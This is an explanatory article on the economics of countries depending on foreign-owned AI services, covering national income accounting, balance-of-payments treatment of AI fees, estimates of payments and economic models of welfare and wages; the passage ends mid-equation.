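# Economic dependency of nations whose work is done by foreign-owned AI

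## What it means for a nation's work to be done by foreign-owned AI

A country depends on foreign-owned AI when systems owned by people or companies abroad do a sizeable part of the work its economy runs on, such as bookkeeping, customer support, translation or programming. An AI system counts as foreign-owned if its owner lives or is incorporated abroad, wherever its servers are, because the owner collects the income. A business that once paid wages to residents, who spent much of the money locally and paid tax on it, now pays a foreign supplier an AI fee (by subscription, by use or by licence) for the same amount of work.

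Most countries are buyers in this market. *AI-as-a-Service* (Quach and Huang, 2026) covers Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, and reports that US platforms drew roughly 70 to 96 percent of chatbot traffic in most of these economies, with China the main exception. Traffic is a poor guide to spending, and payments for foreign AI are still small relative to national income in most places. Economists disagree about whether larger payments would be a problem, partly because they mix up several meanings of "income".

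### Output, value added and national income

A firm's value added is its sales revenue minus what it pays other firms for inputs, which leaves the amount available for wages, profits and taxes. A country's gross domestic product (GDP) is the value added of all producers within its borders, whoever owns those producers. Gross national income (GNI) instead measures the income of the country's residents. The United Nations' System of National Accounts, which sets the rules for statistical offices, defines GNI as GDP plus the income residents earn from abroad, minus the income from domestic production that is payable abroad.

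Ireland shows how far apart the two can drift. According to the Central Statistics Office, in the CSO's _GNI* and De-Globalised Results_, Irish GDP in 2025 was €602 billion and GNI €430 billion. GDP had grown by about €40 billion in a year and GNI by less than €2 billion. For the last quarter of that year the CSO gave the reason: much of the extra value added arose in information and communications, where foreign-owned multinationals dominate, so most of it flowed out again. Even GNI flatters Ireland, since it still includes the depreciation of intellectual property and leased aircraft that belong in substance to foreign groups. The statisticians take that out, along with the income of companies that have moved their headquarters to Ireland, and arrive at a "modified" GNI of €334 billion, or 55 percent of GDP. (Modified GNI did grow, by €12 billion, so residents had a better year than plain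 GNI suggests.)

Dependence on foreign AI mostly won't show up in the gap between GDP and GNI. A firm that buys AI from a supplier abroad is importing an input, and GDP subtracts the cost of inputs, so the fee lowers GDP and GNI together. Gross output, meaning total sales, holds steady, so a country can "produce as much as before" in that sense while its value added shrinks.

### A firm with sales of 100

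*Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) starts from an accounting firm that hands work to a foreign AI agent while its customers stay local. Suppose such a firm has sales of 100 a year, wages of 70 and profit of 30, and buys nothing from other firms, so its value added is 100. It then pays a foreign AI provider 30 to do tasks that cost 50 in wages. Sales stay at 100, but wages fall to 20, profit rises to 50, and domestic value added falls to 70. The owners gain 20 and the displaced workers lose 50, so the net domestic loss is 30, equal to the fee paid abroad.

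That is the position while the released workers earn nothing. If they find work that pays 30, the same as the fee, national income returns to 100, although the workers are 20 worse off than before and the owners 20 better off. If they earn more than 30, the country is richer than it was, even if they earn less than their old wage of 50. This holds only if their new work is additional, because a released bookkeeper who takes a job that another resident would have filled adds nothing to national income.

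The height of the hurdle depends entirely on what the supplier charges.

| | Before AI | Fee of 5 | Fee of 30 | Fee of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI fee | 0 | 5 | 30 | 48 |
| Wages | 70 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Profit | 30 | 75 | 50 | 32 |
| Domestic value added | 100 | 95 | 70 | 52 |
| Released workers must earn elsewhere | – | 5 | 30 | 48 |
| The same, as a share of their old wages | – | 10% | 60% | 96% |

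The firm will buy the AI at any fee below 50. At a fee of 48, the firm saves 2, but the country needs 48 of new income to keep its total income from falling. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) build their model around this mismatch in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*. In their model, firms that adopt AI do not consider that their payments leave the economy or that their choice affects other people's wages.

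In economics, rent is income above what a supplier needs to stay in business. It usually comes from market power or scarcity. Suppose the AI supplier needs 5 to serve this firm, including a share of the cost of training the model. The technology then saves 45 (50 of wages less 5 of real cost), and the fee determines how the firm and the supplier divide that saving. At a fee of 5, the supplier earns no rent and the firm keeps the full 45. At 30, the rent is 25, so the supplier share, the fraction of the saving that the supplier keeps, is 56 percent. At 48, it is 96 percent. The whole fee leaves the country in each case, but only the rent is open to bargaining, because a supplier who gets less than 5 will stop supplying.

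Quach and Huang cite research on US firms that relied heavily on online contract workers before ChatGPT. After its release, these firms cut their spending on contractors and spent only a small fraction of the savings on AI. That looks much closer to the column showing 5 than the one showing 48. But the finding reflects early prices, when AI suppliers were undercutting one another, so it is weak evidence of what they could charge customers who no longer had anyone available to do the work.

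So far the firm has kept its saving as profit. If local competitors adopt the same AI, it may have to cut its prices, say by 20. Sales are then 80, the fee 30, wages 20 and profit 30 again. Value added in money terms falls to 50, but customers save 20, so the total is still 70. Passing the saving on changes who gains but does not change the total, provided that the customers are residents. If they live abroad, the 20 goes abroad too. Levy Yeyati distinguishes income from consumption because cheaper AI can lower local prices enough for residents to consume more out of a smaller domestic income. The customers' 20 may also help with the hurdle, because they can spend it on things that released workers make.

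### Buying the service, hosting the servers, running the model

In the example, the firm buys AI as a service from abroad. Quach and Huang use "AI-as-a-service" for access through subscriptions, cloud contracts or a direct software connection, where the provider trains, hosts, updates and governs the model. The firm's remaining wages and profit stay in its own country. The whole fee, including the parts that cover the supplier's salaries, electricity, chips and rent, is income for residents of other countries.

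Governments often respond by attracting data centres, but hosting a data centre does not give a country ownership of the AI. Suppose the supplier's servers are in the country and 10 of the fee of 30 now covers running them there, of which 4 goes to local power, land and technicians and 6 goes to the foreign owner as profit. GDP is 80, because the data centre produces inside the borders, but national income is 74 (leaving aside the depreciation problem that Ireland has). The hurdle falls from 30 to 26, a much smaller improvement than the GDP figure suggests. The local tax office can at least see the 6 of profit, because it arises in the country.

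These proportions are invented, but the pattern fits what Quach and Huang describe. Investors announced about $286 billion of cross-border projects in AI-related industries in their region between 2022 and 2025, including $123 billion for data centres and $1.3 billion for research and development. Such projects bring construction, land and power revenue and some skilled jobs, while the higher-margin parts of the business usually stay with the foreign owners. Foreign companies often operate the data centres as well. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States. Their initial estimate, based on public data, is that US companies operate 48 percent of them by investment value. A country can also host servers that work mainly for customers abroad, while its own firms pay for models that run in a third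 country.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable computers can download and run, change the flow of income much more. If the service firm runs one itself at a cost of 10 a year, with 5 going to local staff and electricity and 5 to imported chips, only the 5 for chips leaves the country. The foreign laboratory that trained the model collects no fee, so its being foreign makes little difference to the accounts. Quach and Huang point out that the laboratory also can't take the copy back, but they add two reservations. A firm that rents its computing power from a foreign cloud company depends on foreign hardware instead, although it can move the model to another cloud. The firm also has to use a somewhat weaker tool, since the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to six months as of June 2026.

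### The dependency argument

The case for worry runs as follows, with each step needed for the full conclusion.

1. The fees that a country pays for foreign AI are large relative to its national income.
2. Displaced workers and exports do not make up for them.
3. The state cannot tax what leaves.
4. The country cannot credibly refuse the AI or switch to another source.

The country therefore loses fiscal sovereignty, which is the state's practical ability to set its own taxes and spending and to collect the taxes it sets. It also loses bargaining power against its AI suppliers and their home governments.

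The second premise includes exports because a country has to earn the foreign currency in which it pays the fees. An exporting firm that adopts AI may sell enough more abroad to cover its own fees. The accounting firm with local customers has no export sales to offset its fees. Athey and Scott Morton add the more troubling possibility that AI becomes available everywhere at once and lowers the world price of labour-intensive exports.

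*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a scenario in which foreigners begin with 60 percent of the equity in an automated economy. The profits they take home erode the government's revenue base while they hold that stake. Under a 30 percent income tax, however, the state becomes the main domestic saver and gradually acquires their share. This result comes from a model economy and assumes that the tax works. The same simulation also includes a drain through AI rent that becomes permanent unless some policy instrument reaches it, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the third premise is true.

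The fourth premise concerns the outside option, which is what a party can fall back on if negotiations fail. The first premise depends on it, because if the service firm can move to a rival supplier or an open model at a cost of 10, nobody can charge the firm 48, and the fees stay modest.

Cheap AI may be good for a country's income but bad for its bargaining position. At a fee of 5, the country's income barely falls, and its tax base shifts more than it shrinks because most of the old wages have become profit. But the firm has let go of the people who used to do the work. It would lose far more than the 5 it pays if the AI stopped, and that gives the supplier leverage. Levy Yeyati treats this as a problem that grows over time, because as local skills fade, going back to human work costs more and suppliers can ask for more when contracts come up for renewal.

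### The ordinary-import reply

One view is that AI is just another imported input, and that a cheap input makes its buyer richer. Countries routinely import essentials such as oil, fertiliser, medicines and fighter aircraft, and few people call this a loss of sovereignty.

Standard trade theory backs this up. Athey and Scott Morton start with a textbook economy, in which AI is an imported input and all goods trade at fixed world prices, before turning to the cases that concern them. If the country uses a quantity *M* of AI, a small fall in the price raises national income by *M* times that fall. Having no AI is like facing an infinite price, so the arrival of AI at any price that firms will pay cannot lower the country's total income, though it can lower some people's wages. This result assumes that displaced workers move into other jobs. In the service firm example, if the released workers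 find new jobs at close to their old 50, national income rises from 100 to nearly 120. At half their former pay, they would earn 25, enough to clear a hurdle of 5 but not one of 30.

Allas (2026), in *AI and sovereignty*, takes on the claim that buyers cannot refuse or switch. Popular discussion, on her account, treats sovereignty as something a country either has or lacks, when the useful question is how much of it is worth paying for, and in which uses. She cites a McKinsey Global Institute finding that other supplier countries exist in three-quarters of concentrated trade. She then lists four ways out of a squeeze:

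- a near-substitute (synthetic vanillin, if Madagascar withheld its vanilla)
- a different production method (the white pigment titanium dioxide has two industrial routes, which can draw on different ores)
- an older technology, such as a dictionary in place of an AI translator
- rebuilding the industry at home

They get steadily more expensive, and the last takes years. Sovereignty then resembles insurance, worth buying until the premium exceeds the expected damage. Allas acknowledges that, unlike insurance, a domestic capability can produce knowledge, skills and bargaining power even if the feared event never happens.

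Others go further and argue that the premium is usually too high. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) calls self-sufficiency a strategic miscalculation, on the grounds that extreme specialisation across borders made the technology advance so fast. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that indebted governments in poorer countries have little room in their budgets for costly AI industrial policy, and would do better to help businesses put existing AI to productive use. *Competing Views of Sovereignty* (2026) observes that countries which lead in a sector tend to tell others that sovereignty in it matters little, which is a reason to check such arguments but not to assume they are false.

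Allas's list is a good way to check it. For the service firm, the near-substitute is another company's model, and that company may well be subject to the same government as the first. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models for more than two weeks. A firm that had switched to another American supplier would still have been exposed to such orders. An open-weight model is a better fallback if the firm has the computers to run it. Going back to the older technology means rehiring people to do the work that once cost 50 in wages, which is feasible in the first year but much harder after ten years in which nobody has trained for the job.

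## AI payments in the balance of payments

Part of the dependency argument's second premise is that exports won't make up for the AI fees. This can be checked in the balance of payments, the record of all transactions between a country's residents and the rest of the world. Its current account covers trade in goods and services, cross-border income (wages, interest, dividends) and transfers such as the money migrants send home. Its financial account covers transactions in assets between residents and foreigners, from bank deposits to whole companies. There is also a small capital account, which hardly matters for AI.

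### Where each payment appears

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) sets the rules for balance of payments accounts in a manual, and it released the text of the seventh edition in March 2025. The IMF's draft services chapter, *Chapter 11 Services Account*, classifies AI systems such as chatbots as computer services, alongside cloud computing. The classification of a licence depends on what the customer may do with the software. A bank that pays to run a foreign model on its own machines is buying a licence to use it, which is a computer service. A phone maker that pays to build the same model into its handsets is buying a licence to reproduce and distribute it, and that payment goes under charges for the use of intellectual property.

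It matters even more who sends the bill. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing*, a consultation draft, explains this with invented sums. If customers in country A pay 100 to a company in country B, A records an import of 100 in computer services. If they pay the 100 to that company's subsidiary in A, which runs a data centre there, both parties are residents of A and the payment never enters the balance of payments. When the subsidiary sends its parent a dividend of 40, A records only that 40, as investment income. (If the subsidiary keeps the profit, statisticians still record it as income that the parent has earned and reinvested.)

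| Payment | Entry in the buyer's current account |
|---|---|
| AI subscription or metered use, billed from abroad | Import of computer services |
| Cloud contract that includes AI, billed from abroad | Import of computer services |
| The same contract, billed by a local affiliate | None |
| Licence to run a foreign model in-house | Import of computer services |
| Licence to resell a model or build it into products | Charges for the use of intellectual property |
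| Profit of the supplier's local affiliate | Investment income paid abroad |

AI that takes over a whole business process, such as payroll or customer service, is harder to classify. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts would treat it as a computing service if it mainly automates standard tasks, and as management consulting if it mainly provides advice. The group notes that this kind of AI replaces labour, whereas most cloud services replace equipment. Some of the payments that matter most for displaced workers may therefore be recorded in the same category as human consultants' fees.

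### Why the accounts balance

Each transaction has two entries. Take the accounting firm that pays a foreign AI supplier 30. The first entry is an import of 30, and the second depends on how the firm pays. If it uses dollars from an account in New York, the country's foreign assets fall by 30. If it pays in local currency and the supplier leaves the money in a local bank, the country's debts to foreigners rise by 30. In both cases the country's net foreign assets (what residents own abroad minus what they owe) are 30 lower. Added up over all transactions, and leaving out the capital account, this gives

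*current account balance = increase in foreign assets − increase in foreign debts.*

The national accounts provide a second identity:

*current account balance = national saving − domestic investment.*

A country that spends more on consumption and investment than it earns has to get the difference from foreigners. A larger AI bill therefore widens the current account deficit unless residents offset it by earning more or spending less elsewhere.

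### Ways of meeting the bill

Exports are the least painful source of foreign currency if AI has made the exporters more productive. If it hasn't, the country must export more of its output to pay for the same AI, leaving residents less to consume. How fast exports must grow depends on the size of the AI bill and on what displaced workers do next.

Other imports may also fall. If the AI replaces something the country already bought abroad, such as an older software licence or a foreign consultant, a foreign supplier bears the loss. Otherwise imports fall because residents have become poorer, and domestic income can fall by much more than the AI fee. Suppose the displaced workers find no other work, residents spend everything they earn, and a third of their spending goes on imports. A fee of 30 first lowers domestic income by 30. Residents then buy 10 less from abroad and 20 less from local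 businesses, whose owners and staff cut their own spending in turn. If prices and the exchange rate don't move, spending keeps falling until imports are down by 30. By then domestic income has fallen by 90, and much of that loss falls on shops and tradespeople who had nothing to do with AI.

A weaker currency can prevent part of that slump by making exports cheaper for foreigners and imports more expensive at home. Exporters gain, but people who buy imported fuel or medicine pay more, as does anyone with debts in dollars. The AI fee also rises if the supplier charges in dollars. Suppose a firm uses AI to replace workers whose wages totaled 50. If the dollar becomes 10 percent more expensive, a fee of 5 rises to 5.5, which makes little difference to the firm. A fee of 48 rises to 52.8, and the firm would save money by rehiring its staff, if it can still find them. A supplier that charges a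 high fee therefore has some reason to restrain its prices, or to charge less in countries with weak currencies.

Borrowing from abroad lets residents keep spending now and repay later, but the interest they pay is also an outflow in the current account. A firm that earns more by using AI may repay its loans easily. If the government borrows to support people who have lost their jobs, future taxpayers bear the cost, and lenders may ask for higher interest rates as the debt grows.

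The country can also sell assets, and it can raise more this way if it already owns a lot abroad. Residents who sell foreign shares give up the income from them, and when residents sell local companies or land to foreigners, the future profits go abroad. The central bank can spend its reserves of foreign currency, which supports the exchange rate until the reserves run low. A foreign company that builds a data centre also brings in money, but much of it leaves immediately to pay for imported chips, and the profits leave later.

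### How large the payments are

Official statistics have no separate figure for AI imports. Quach and Huang of the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO) therefore estimated what twelve economies in the region, excluding China, pay to OpenAI. They multiplied the company's annualised revenue, about $25 billion, by each economy's share of worldwide web traffic to ChatGPT from January to June 2026. The Philippines had 2.33 percent of the traffic, so the upper estimate of its payments is $582.5 million a year. For the lower estimate, $349.5 million, they used only the roughly 60 percent of revenue that comes from consumer subscriptions.

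The twelve upper estimates total $4.1 billion, and the lower ones about $2.5 billion. The upper total is about 0.7 percent of the group's imports of digitally delivered services (those delivered over computer networks), but the share varies widely within the group.

| | Share of ChatGPT traffic | Estimated payments, $ million | Share of digitally delivered service imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.23% | 635–1,058 | 0.35–0.59% |
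| Indonesia | 3.29% | 494–823 | 1.6–2.7% |
| Philippines | 2.33% | 350–583 | 2.4–4.0% |
| South Korea | 2.23% | 335–558 | 0.38–0.63% |
| Malaysia | 0.86% | 129–215 | 0.48–0.80% |
| Singapore | 0.54% | 81–135 | 0.04–0.07% |
| Cambodia | 0.08% | 12–20 | 1.8–3.0% |

The method assumes that a visit brings in the same revenue everywhere. Indonesia has 78 percent of Japan's traffic, so the method assigns it 78 percent of Japan's bill, although Indonesians are much poorer and presumably less likely to pay for a subscription. The estimates of payments to OpenAI are therefore probably too high for Indonesia, the Philippines and Cambodia, and too low for Japan. The revenue and traffic figures are from 2026, but the service import figures are from 2025.

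The estimate omits many AI payments, though, including those for Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, and AI included in cloud contracts and office software. Quach and Huang also list use through APIs (direct connections between a customer's software and the model) as an omission. The upper estimate does include OpenAI's API revenue, because it allocates all the company's revenue, but it allocates that revenue by visits to a website that API customers need not visit. Quach and Huang call the result an order-of-magnitude proxy, which seems right.

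Anthropic's revenue gives an idea of how much is missing. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a news report on the company's listing documents. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, estimates annualised revenue at $80 billion by the end of October 2026, more than three times the OpenAI revenue in the AMRO calculation. If the foreign share is still a third, customers outside the United States buy about $27 billion of Anthropic's services a year. This figure can't be broken down by country, but it is over six times the AMRO total for OpenAI, which covers only twelve countries.

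The sums are also growing so quickly that any estimate soon goes out of date. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at more than $11.5 billion, up from $787 million a year earlier. Payments that are small relative to national income today could stop being small within a few years, though such rapid growth can't continue for long.

*Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025), a staff paper of the World Trade Organization (WTO), simulates how AI would shift production and trade under four scenarios, which differ in how far less-prepared economies catch up. Quach and Huang cite it for the estimate that imports could meet up to 78 percent of AI demand in countries that are net importers of AI. This simulated figure is a share of demand, so the size of the import bill also depends on how much a country spends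 on AI. At 78 percent, AI imports would equal 0.39 percent of GDP in a country that spends 0.5 percent of its GDP on AI, and 3.9 percent in one that spends 5 percent.

### Why official statistics miss them

The simplest reason is that AI is often bundled with other services. A company pays one invoice for storage, computing, office software and an AI assistant, and often doesn't know how much of it was for the AI. Anthropic sells a large part of its output this way. According to Eastmoney's report, about 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through distribution partners such as Amazon and Google, and less than 20 percent of its revenue came from subscriptions.

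When a foreign AI provider sells through a local affiliate, the customer's payment may not appear in the balance of payments. Quach and Huang give the example of a Singaporean firm that pays Amazon's local cloud company in Singapore dollars, which is a domestic transaction. The affiliate may later pay its group for services, intellectual property or equipment, or send profits home, and each of these is recorded under its own heading. A statistician who looks only at imports of computer services could wrongly conclude that a country with many such affiliates buys very little foreign AI.

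Billing through a third country can also obscure where an import comes from. Suppose customers in country A pay 100 to a headquarters in country C, while a subsidiary in country B runs the servers. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts considers an import from B the ideal entry, but recommends recording an import from C because hardly anyone can trace where the computing took place. A's total imports are 100 either way, but the change in partner country is a serious problem for anyone trying to work out which government could cut off the supply or tax the supplier. Luxembourg hosts billing centres for cloud companies that have neither their headquarters nor their software there. In 2016, Ireland and the Netherlands accounted for 53 percent of computer service exports from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but only 2 percent of the group's GDP.

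Better surveys could help measure AI payments, but early attempts have been discouraging. When the European Union's statistical office asked member states in September 2025 how they measured cloud transactions, about half replied, and they reported serious difficulty measuring most cross-border activity. The United States added questions about cloud sales to its surveys of multinational companies, but few companies answered, and some that sold no cloud services reported cloud revenue because they had moved their own computing to the cloud. The closest thing to a data series on AI payments is the American figure for imports of cloud computing and data storage, which rose from 1 percent of computer service imports in 2006 to 22 percent in 2024.

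The new manual won't solve this by itself, because AI is one item in a long list of computer services and has no separate line in the manual's overview of the services account. Adoption will also take time. The UN Statistical Commission endorsed a companion manual on services trade in March 2026, according to ATTA's *UN Tourism Advances Global Standards for Tourism Measurement* (2026). The WTO's *Services Trade Statistics Academy* scheduled a first course on it for October, aimed at statisticians from developing economies. Until the new figures arrive, payment records, tax records and suppliers' accounts are likely to be more informative than the balance of payments.

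### A model with imported AI and costly debt

With so little data, economists have to use models to study how AI imports affect a country's debts. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models a typical Latin American economy, where about half of all workers are informal, meaning they work outside labour law and the tax system. In the model, formal firms use machinery, formal workers and imported AI to make goods that can be traded abroad. Informal firms use only labour and sell to local customers. Workers move freely between the two sectors, so both pay the same wage.

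Foreign debt next period equals today's debt with interest, plus the AI import bill, minus what is left of formal output after residents have consumed and invested. The interest rate rises with the debt:

*r = r\* + ψ(e^(D − D̄) − 1)*

Here *r\** is the world interest rate, *D* is the country's debt, and *D̄* is its normal level. The coefficient *ψ* sets how strongly lenders react to extra debt. The economists gave it a value of 5.49, the median of estimates for 13 Latin American economies, and set normal debt at 0.1 in the model's units. The penalty for extra debt is then harsh, since debt 1 percent above normal adds about half a percentage point to the quarterly interest rate.

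They then lowered the world price of AI by 1 percent and let it drift back slowly. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap workers for AI when AI gets cheaper, so they did this twice. They set the elasticity to 1.5 for the case where AI replaces formal workers and to 0.8 for the case where the two work better together. No direct estimate of this elasticity exists for Latin America.

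| Change over 20 quarters, in thousandths | AI replaces formal workers | AI complements them |
|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Real wage | +4.5 | +16.6 to +16.7 |
| Foreign debt | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The effects are tiny because the shock is small. Debt falls in both cases because formal firms produce more tradable output, and wages rise even where AI displaces formal workers. Formal employment falls only when the elasticity exceeds about 1.35, since cheaper AI also leads firms to invest and expand. Informal employment grows more than formal employment in both cases, even when AI and formal workers are complements. This less welcome result gets little attention in the paper.

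The debt result is the weakest part. Montes-Rojas and colleagues wrongly present the debt equation as a rearrangement of the country's budget equation. *D* is a liability in the debt equation but an asset in the budget equation, so whether a fall in *D* is good for the country depends on which equation is used. They also attribute the lower debt in the substitution case to a shrinking AI import bill. But with an elasticity of 1.5, a price cut of 1 percent raises the quantity of AI that firms buy by nearly 1.5 percent at a given output, so the bill should grow. The lower debt would then have to come entirely from higher output.

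Even if the result holds, it covers a narrower case than the dependency argument does. A country usually gains when something it already imports becomes cheaper, and in the model, displaced workers immediately find informal work at the going wage. Montes-Rojas and colleagues also describe a shock closer to the pessimists' concern, in which firms shift towards AI while its price stays the same. If AI and workers are substitutes, formal employment then drops sharply, the trade balance worsens, and foreign debt grows faster than when lower prices drive adoption. They warn that even a fall in price could temporarily worsen the trade balance of a country whose formal firms expand little or whose exports respond weakly.

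### Is a deficit in AI services harmful?

Most countries buy more of most things than they sell, and a deficit in one kind of service means only that. South Korea paid OpenAI perhaps half a billion dollars a year, by AMRO's estimate, but two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, supplied 79 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, an essential component of AI hardware, in the first quarter of 2026. Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam also export components for the computers that run AI. Counting only AI subscriptions would show a deficit in all four countries and leave out these exports.

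A country can cover a deficit with one partner with earnings from another, for example by paying American AI companies with money it earned by selling furniture to Germany. Quach and Huang report that ASEAN+3 as a whole, including China, was still a net exporter of computer services in 2025, with a surplus that had grown since 2020. They also report that it paid more for intellectual property than it received and that its balance in other business services was weakening. For a country like the Philippines, falling exports of outsourced office work could do more damage than its payments for AI.

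An overall current account deficit deserves more attention, but it isn't harmful in itself. If a country borrows at 5 percent to adopt AI that earns 10 percent, it can pay the interest and still profit. Borrowing becomes a problem when it funds consumption that the country's income no longer covers, particularly if the debts are in dollars and the central bank's reserves are small. Quach and Huang see the greatest risk in economies that sell little to the AI industry and have trouble turning imported AI into higher productivity.

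Conversely, a balanced current account does not prove that an economy is doing well. In the example where the accounting firm's fee of 30 set off a slump, domestic income fell by 90 and residents could no longer afford as many imports, so the current account returned to exactly where it began.

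## When cheaper foreign AI raises or lowers national income

In the slump described above, a fee of 30 cost the country 90 in income because the displaced workers never found other jobs. If they do find other jobs, standard trade theory predicts that a fall in the price of an imported input makes the country as a whole richer. Two recent models of foreign AI predict less favorable outcomes because they drop some of the assumptions behind that result.

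### Why a cheaper import normally raises income

Suppose a country buys 100 units of AI at a price of 3 each, and the price falls to 2. If firms keep the same plans, the bill drops from 300 to 200 and national income rises by 100. Firms change their plans only if they earn more by doing so, so the country gains at least 100. Now suppose they respond by using 140 units. At the old price, that plan would have earned no more than the original one, and the price cut saves 140 on it, so the country gains at most 140. As the price change gets smaller, these two limits converge on the quantity imported times the fall in price, which is the figure from Athey and Scott Morton's benchmark model given earlier.

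Cheaper foreign AI therefore changes national income little while imports are small. If a country spends 0.5 percent of its income on foreign AI, a price cut of 10 percent raises its income by about 0.05 percent. Larger gains have to come from uses of AI that weren't worthwhile at the old price. *AI meets trade* (2026), which simulates the OECD and G20 economies, estimates AI's total effect on growth in income per person at 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year over the next decade. In the simulations, countries that are slow to adopt AI still gain from cheaper imports made with it, but they need to adopt it themselves to stay competitive.

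The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Everyone who wants a job must have one, so that displaced workers produce something else. World prices must not depend on what the country does. Firms must sell at cost, because otherwise the plan that maximizes their profit may not maximize total income. Residents must own the country's firms, land and machines, or part of the gain goes abroad as profit.

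Even when all this holds, some workers earn less. In the benchmark model, the country makes two goods and trades both at world prices. Both industries employ skilled and unskilled workers, and one also uses AI. The selling price is fixed in the industry without AI, so if one kind of worker earns more there, the other must earn less. Cheaper AI therefore always lowers one of the two wages. The industry that uses AI grows and bids up the wage of the kind of worker it relies on most, while the other kind's wage falls.

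Workers who lose from cheaper AI would normally welcome a higher AI price, much as workers in a protected industry welcome a tariff. Athey and Scott Morton describe an exception they call "double harm". AI first replaces mostly unskilled workers, and their wage falls. As AI gets cheaper, it replaces skilled workers too, until unskilled people again make up a large part of the few who remain. From then on, the unskilled wage rises when AI gets cheaper and falls when it gets more expensive, although it may still be lower than before AI arrived. If the supplier then uses its market power to raise the price, it hurts the same workers a second time.

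### A foreign monopolist with two fees

Athey and Scott Morton's main model departs further from the textbook. In it, AI that replaces labour pushes workers out of the firms that adopt it. Economists often compare a new technology to an oil boom, in which the growing industry instead pulls workers away from everything else and local services become expensive. The model has two sectors that sell only to local customers. Sector A is competitive and employs both kinds of workers. Sector B has many firms with slightly different products, and customers value the variety. Each firm in B pays a domestic licence fee, which goes back to households. If it uses AI, it also pays the foreign monopolist a fixed access fee and a usage fee for every unit it produces. A firm that adopts AI needs no unskilled workers. The displaced workers all move to sector A, where each extra worker adds less than the one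 before, so their wage falls.

Welfare here means real income. The ratio of welfare with AI (*W₁*) to welfare without it (*W₀*) is the product of three terms:

*W₁/W₀ = (m₀/m₁)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)*

The first term compares unit costs in sector B before AI (*m₀*) and after it (*m₁*), and *α* is the share of income that households spend in that sector. The second term covers variety, where *F* is the licence fee, *φ* is the access fee, and *σ* measures how readily customers switch between products. The last term is domestic income, which excludes everything paid to the supplier.

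In an invented example, let *α* be one half and *σ* be 3, and suppose that AI cuts unit costs by 30 percent, the access fee is a quarter of the licence fee, and domestic income falls by 10 percent. The three terms are 1.20, 0.95 and 0.90, so welfare is 2 percent higher than without AI. If the supplier raises its usage fee until unit costs are only 10 percent lower than without AI, the first term falls to 1.05 and welfare is 10 percent lower than without AI, even if income drops no further.

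The formula slightly understates the effect of income. In the paper's equation for the number of firms, lower income also means fewer firms and less variety, so the last term should have an exponent of 1 + *α*/(*σ* − 1), which is 1.25 here. This correction turns the 2 percent gain into a 1 percent loss.

How far can the monopolist go? A firm will keep using AI only if going back to human workers would not pay, given the wages that prevail once all its rivals have adopted. Let *s* be the cost of skilled labour per unit of output at those wages and *u* the cost of the unskilled labour that AI replaces. The highest usage fee that firms will accept is

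*p = (s + u) × (F/(F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − s*

Athey and Scott Morton call this limit the adoption frontier. With no access fee it reduces to *p = u*, so AI can cost at most what the displaced workers would cost. If *s* is 40 and *u* is 50, the supplier can charge up to 50. If it also charges an access fee equal to a quarter of the licence fee, the limit drops to 40.5, because a firm that gives up AI saves the access fee as well. Falling wages also lower the limit. If displaced workers crowd into sector A and *u* falls to 40, the supplier can charge at most 40, even without an access fee.

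Capping only one fee achieves little because the supplier can raise the other along the frontier. If the government limits the usage fee to 30 in the example where *u* is 50, firms would accept an access fee of up to 65 percent of the licence fee before giving up AI, compared with 25 percent when the usage fee was 40.5. The supplier recovers much of what it lost, and the higher access fee drives some firms out of business. To prevent this, a price rule would have to cover both fees. In the later version of the paper, Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist typically charges both fees and sets them at the frontier.

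Double harm comes easily in this model. Firms with AI employ no unskilled workers, so a slightly higher fee brings no jobs back. It just makes the products of sector B more expensive for people whose wages have already fallen. (Unskilled workers may escape the second loss if sector A needs the two kinds of labour in nearly fixed proportions.)

The result depends on adoption being all or nothing. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models firms that shift gradually from workers to domestically built AI. In this model, a monopolist charges more for AI than competing suppliers would, so firms use less of it. The wages of the workers it competes with therefore fall less, but the total gain is also smaller. The monopolist's profit also stays in the country, where the state can tax some of it and redistribute it.

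Athey and Scott Morton argue that national income can fall because adopting firms ignore both the money leaving the country and the fall in other people's wages. In a fully competitive economy, neither omission would lower total income, because a lower wage saves money for whoever hires the worker next, and a firm that pays a foreign supplier gets work worth at least the fee. Unemployment can't explain the losses either, since everyone in the model has a job. The losses probably come from markups in sector B and from access fees that reduce variety. A supplier that charges as much as firms will pay leaves little gain to offset them. Neither sector exports anything, and the main text doesn't explain how the country earns the money to pay its supplier.

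### Exporters, local services and a wage floor

Levy Yeyati focuses on that question in a model of an economy with exporters, local services that can use AI (such as accounting for local customers), and services that only humans can provide (such as personal care). As AI displaces workers, wages fall until they reach the lowest pay people will accept. Further displacement then leaves people without paid work.

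The exporters' output, *Yₜ*, has two uses. Residents consume some of it, and the country sells the rest abroad to pay for AI. If *E* is residents' total spending, *γₜ* the share of it that goes on traded goods and *γₙ* the share that goes on local services open to AI, then

*Yₜ = γₜE + μₜYₜ + μₙγₙE*

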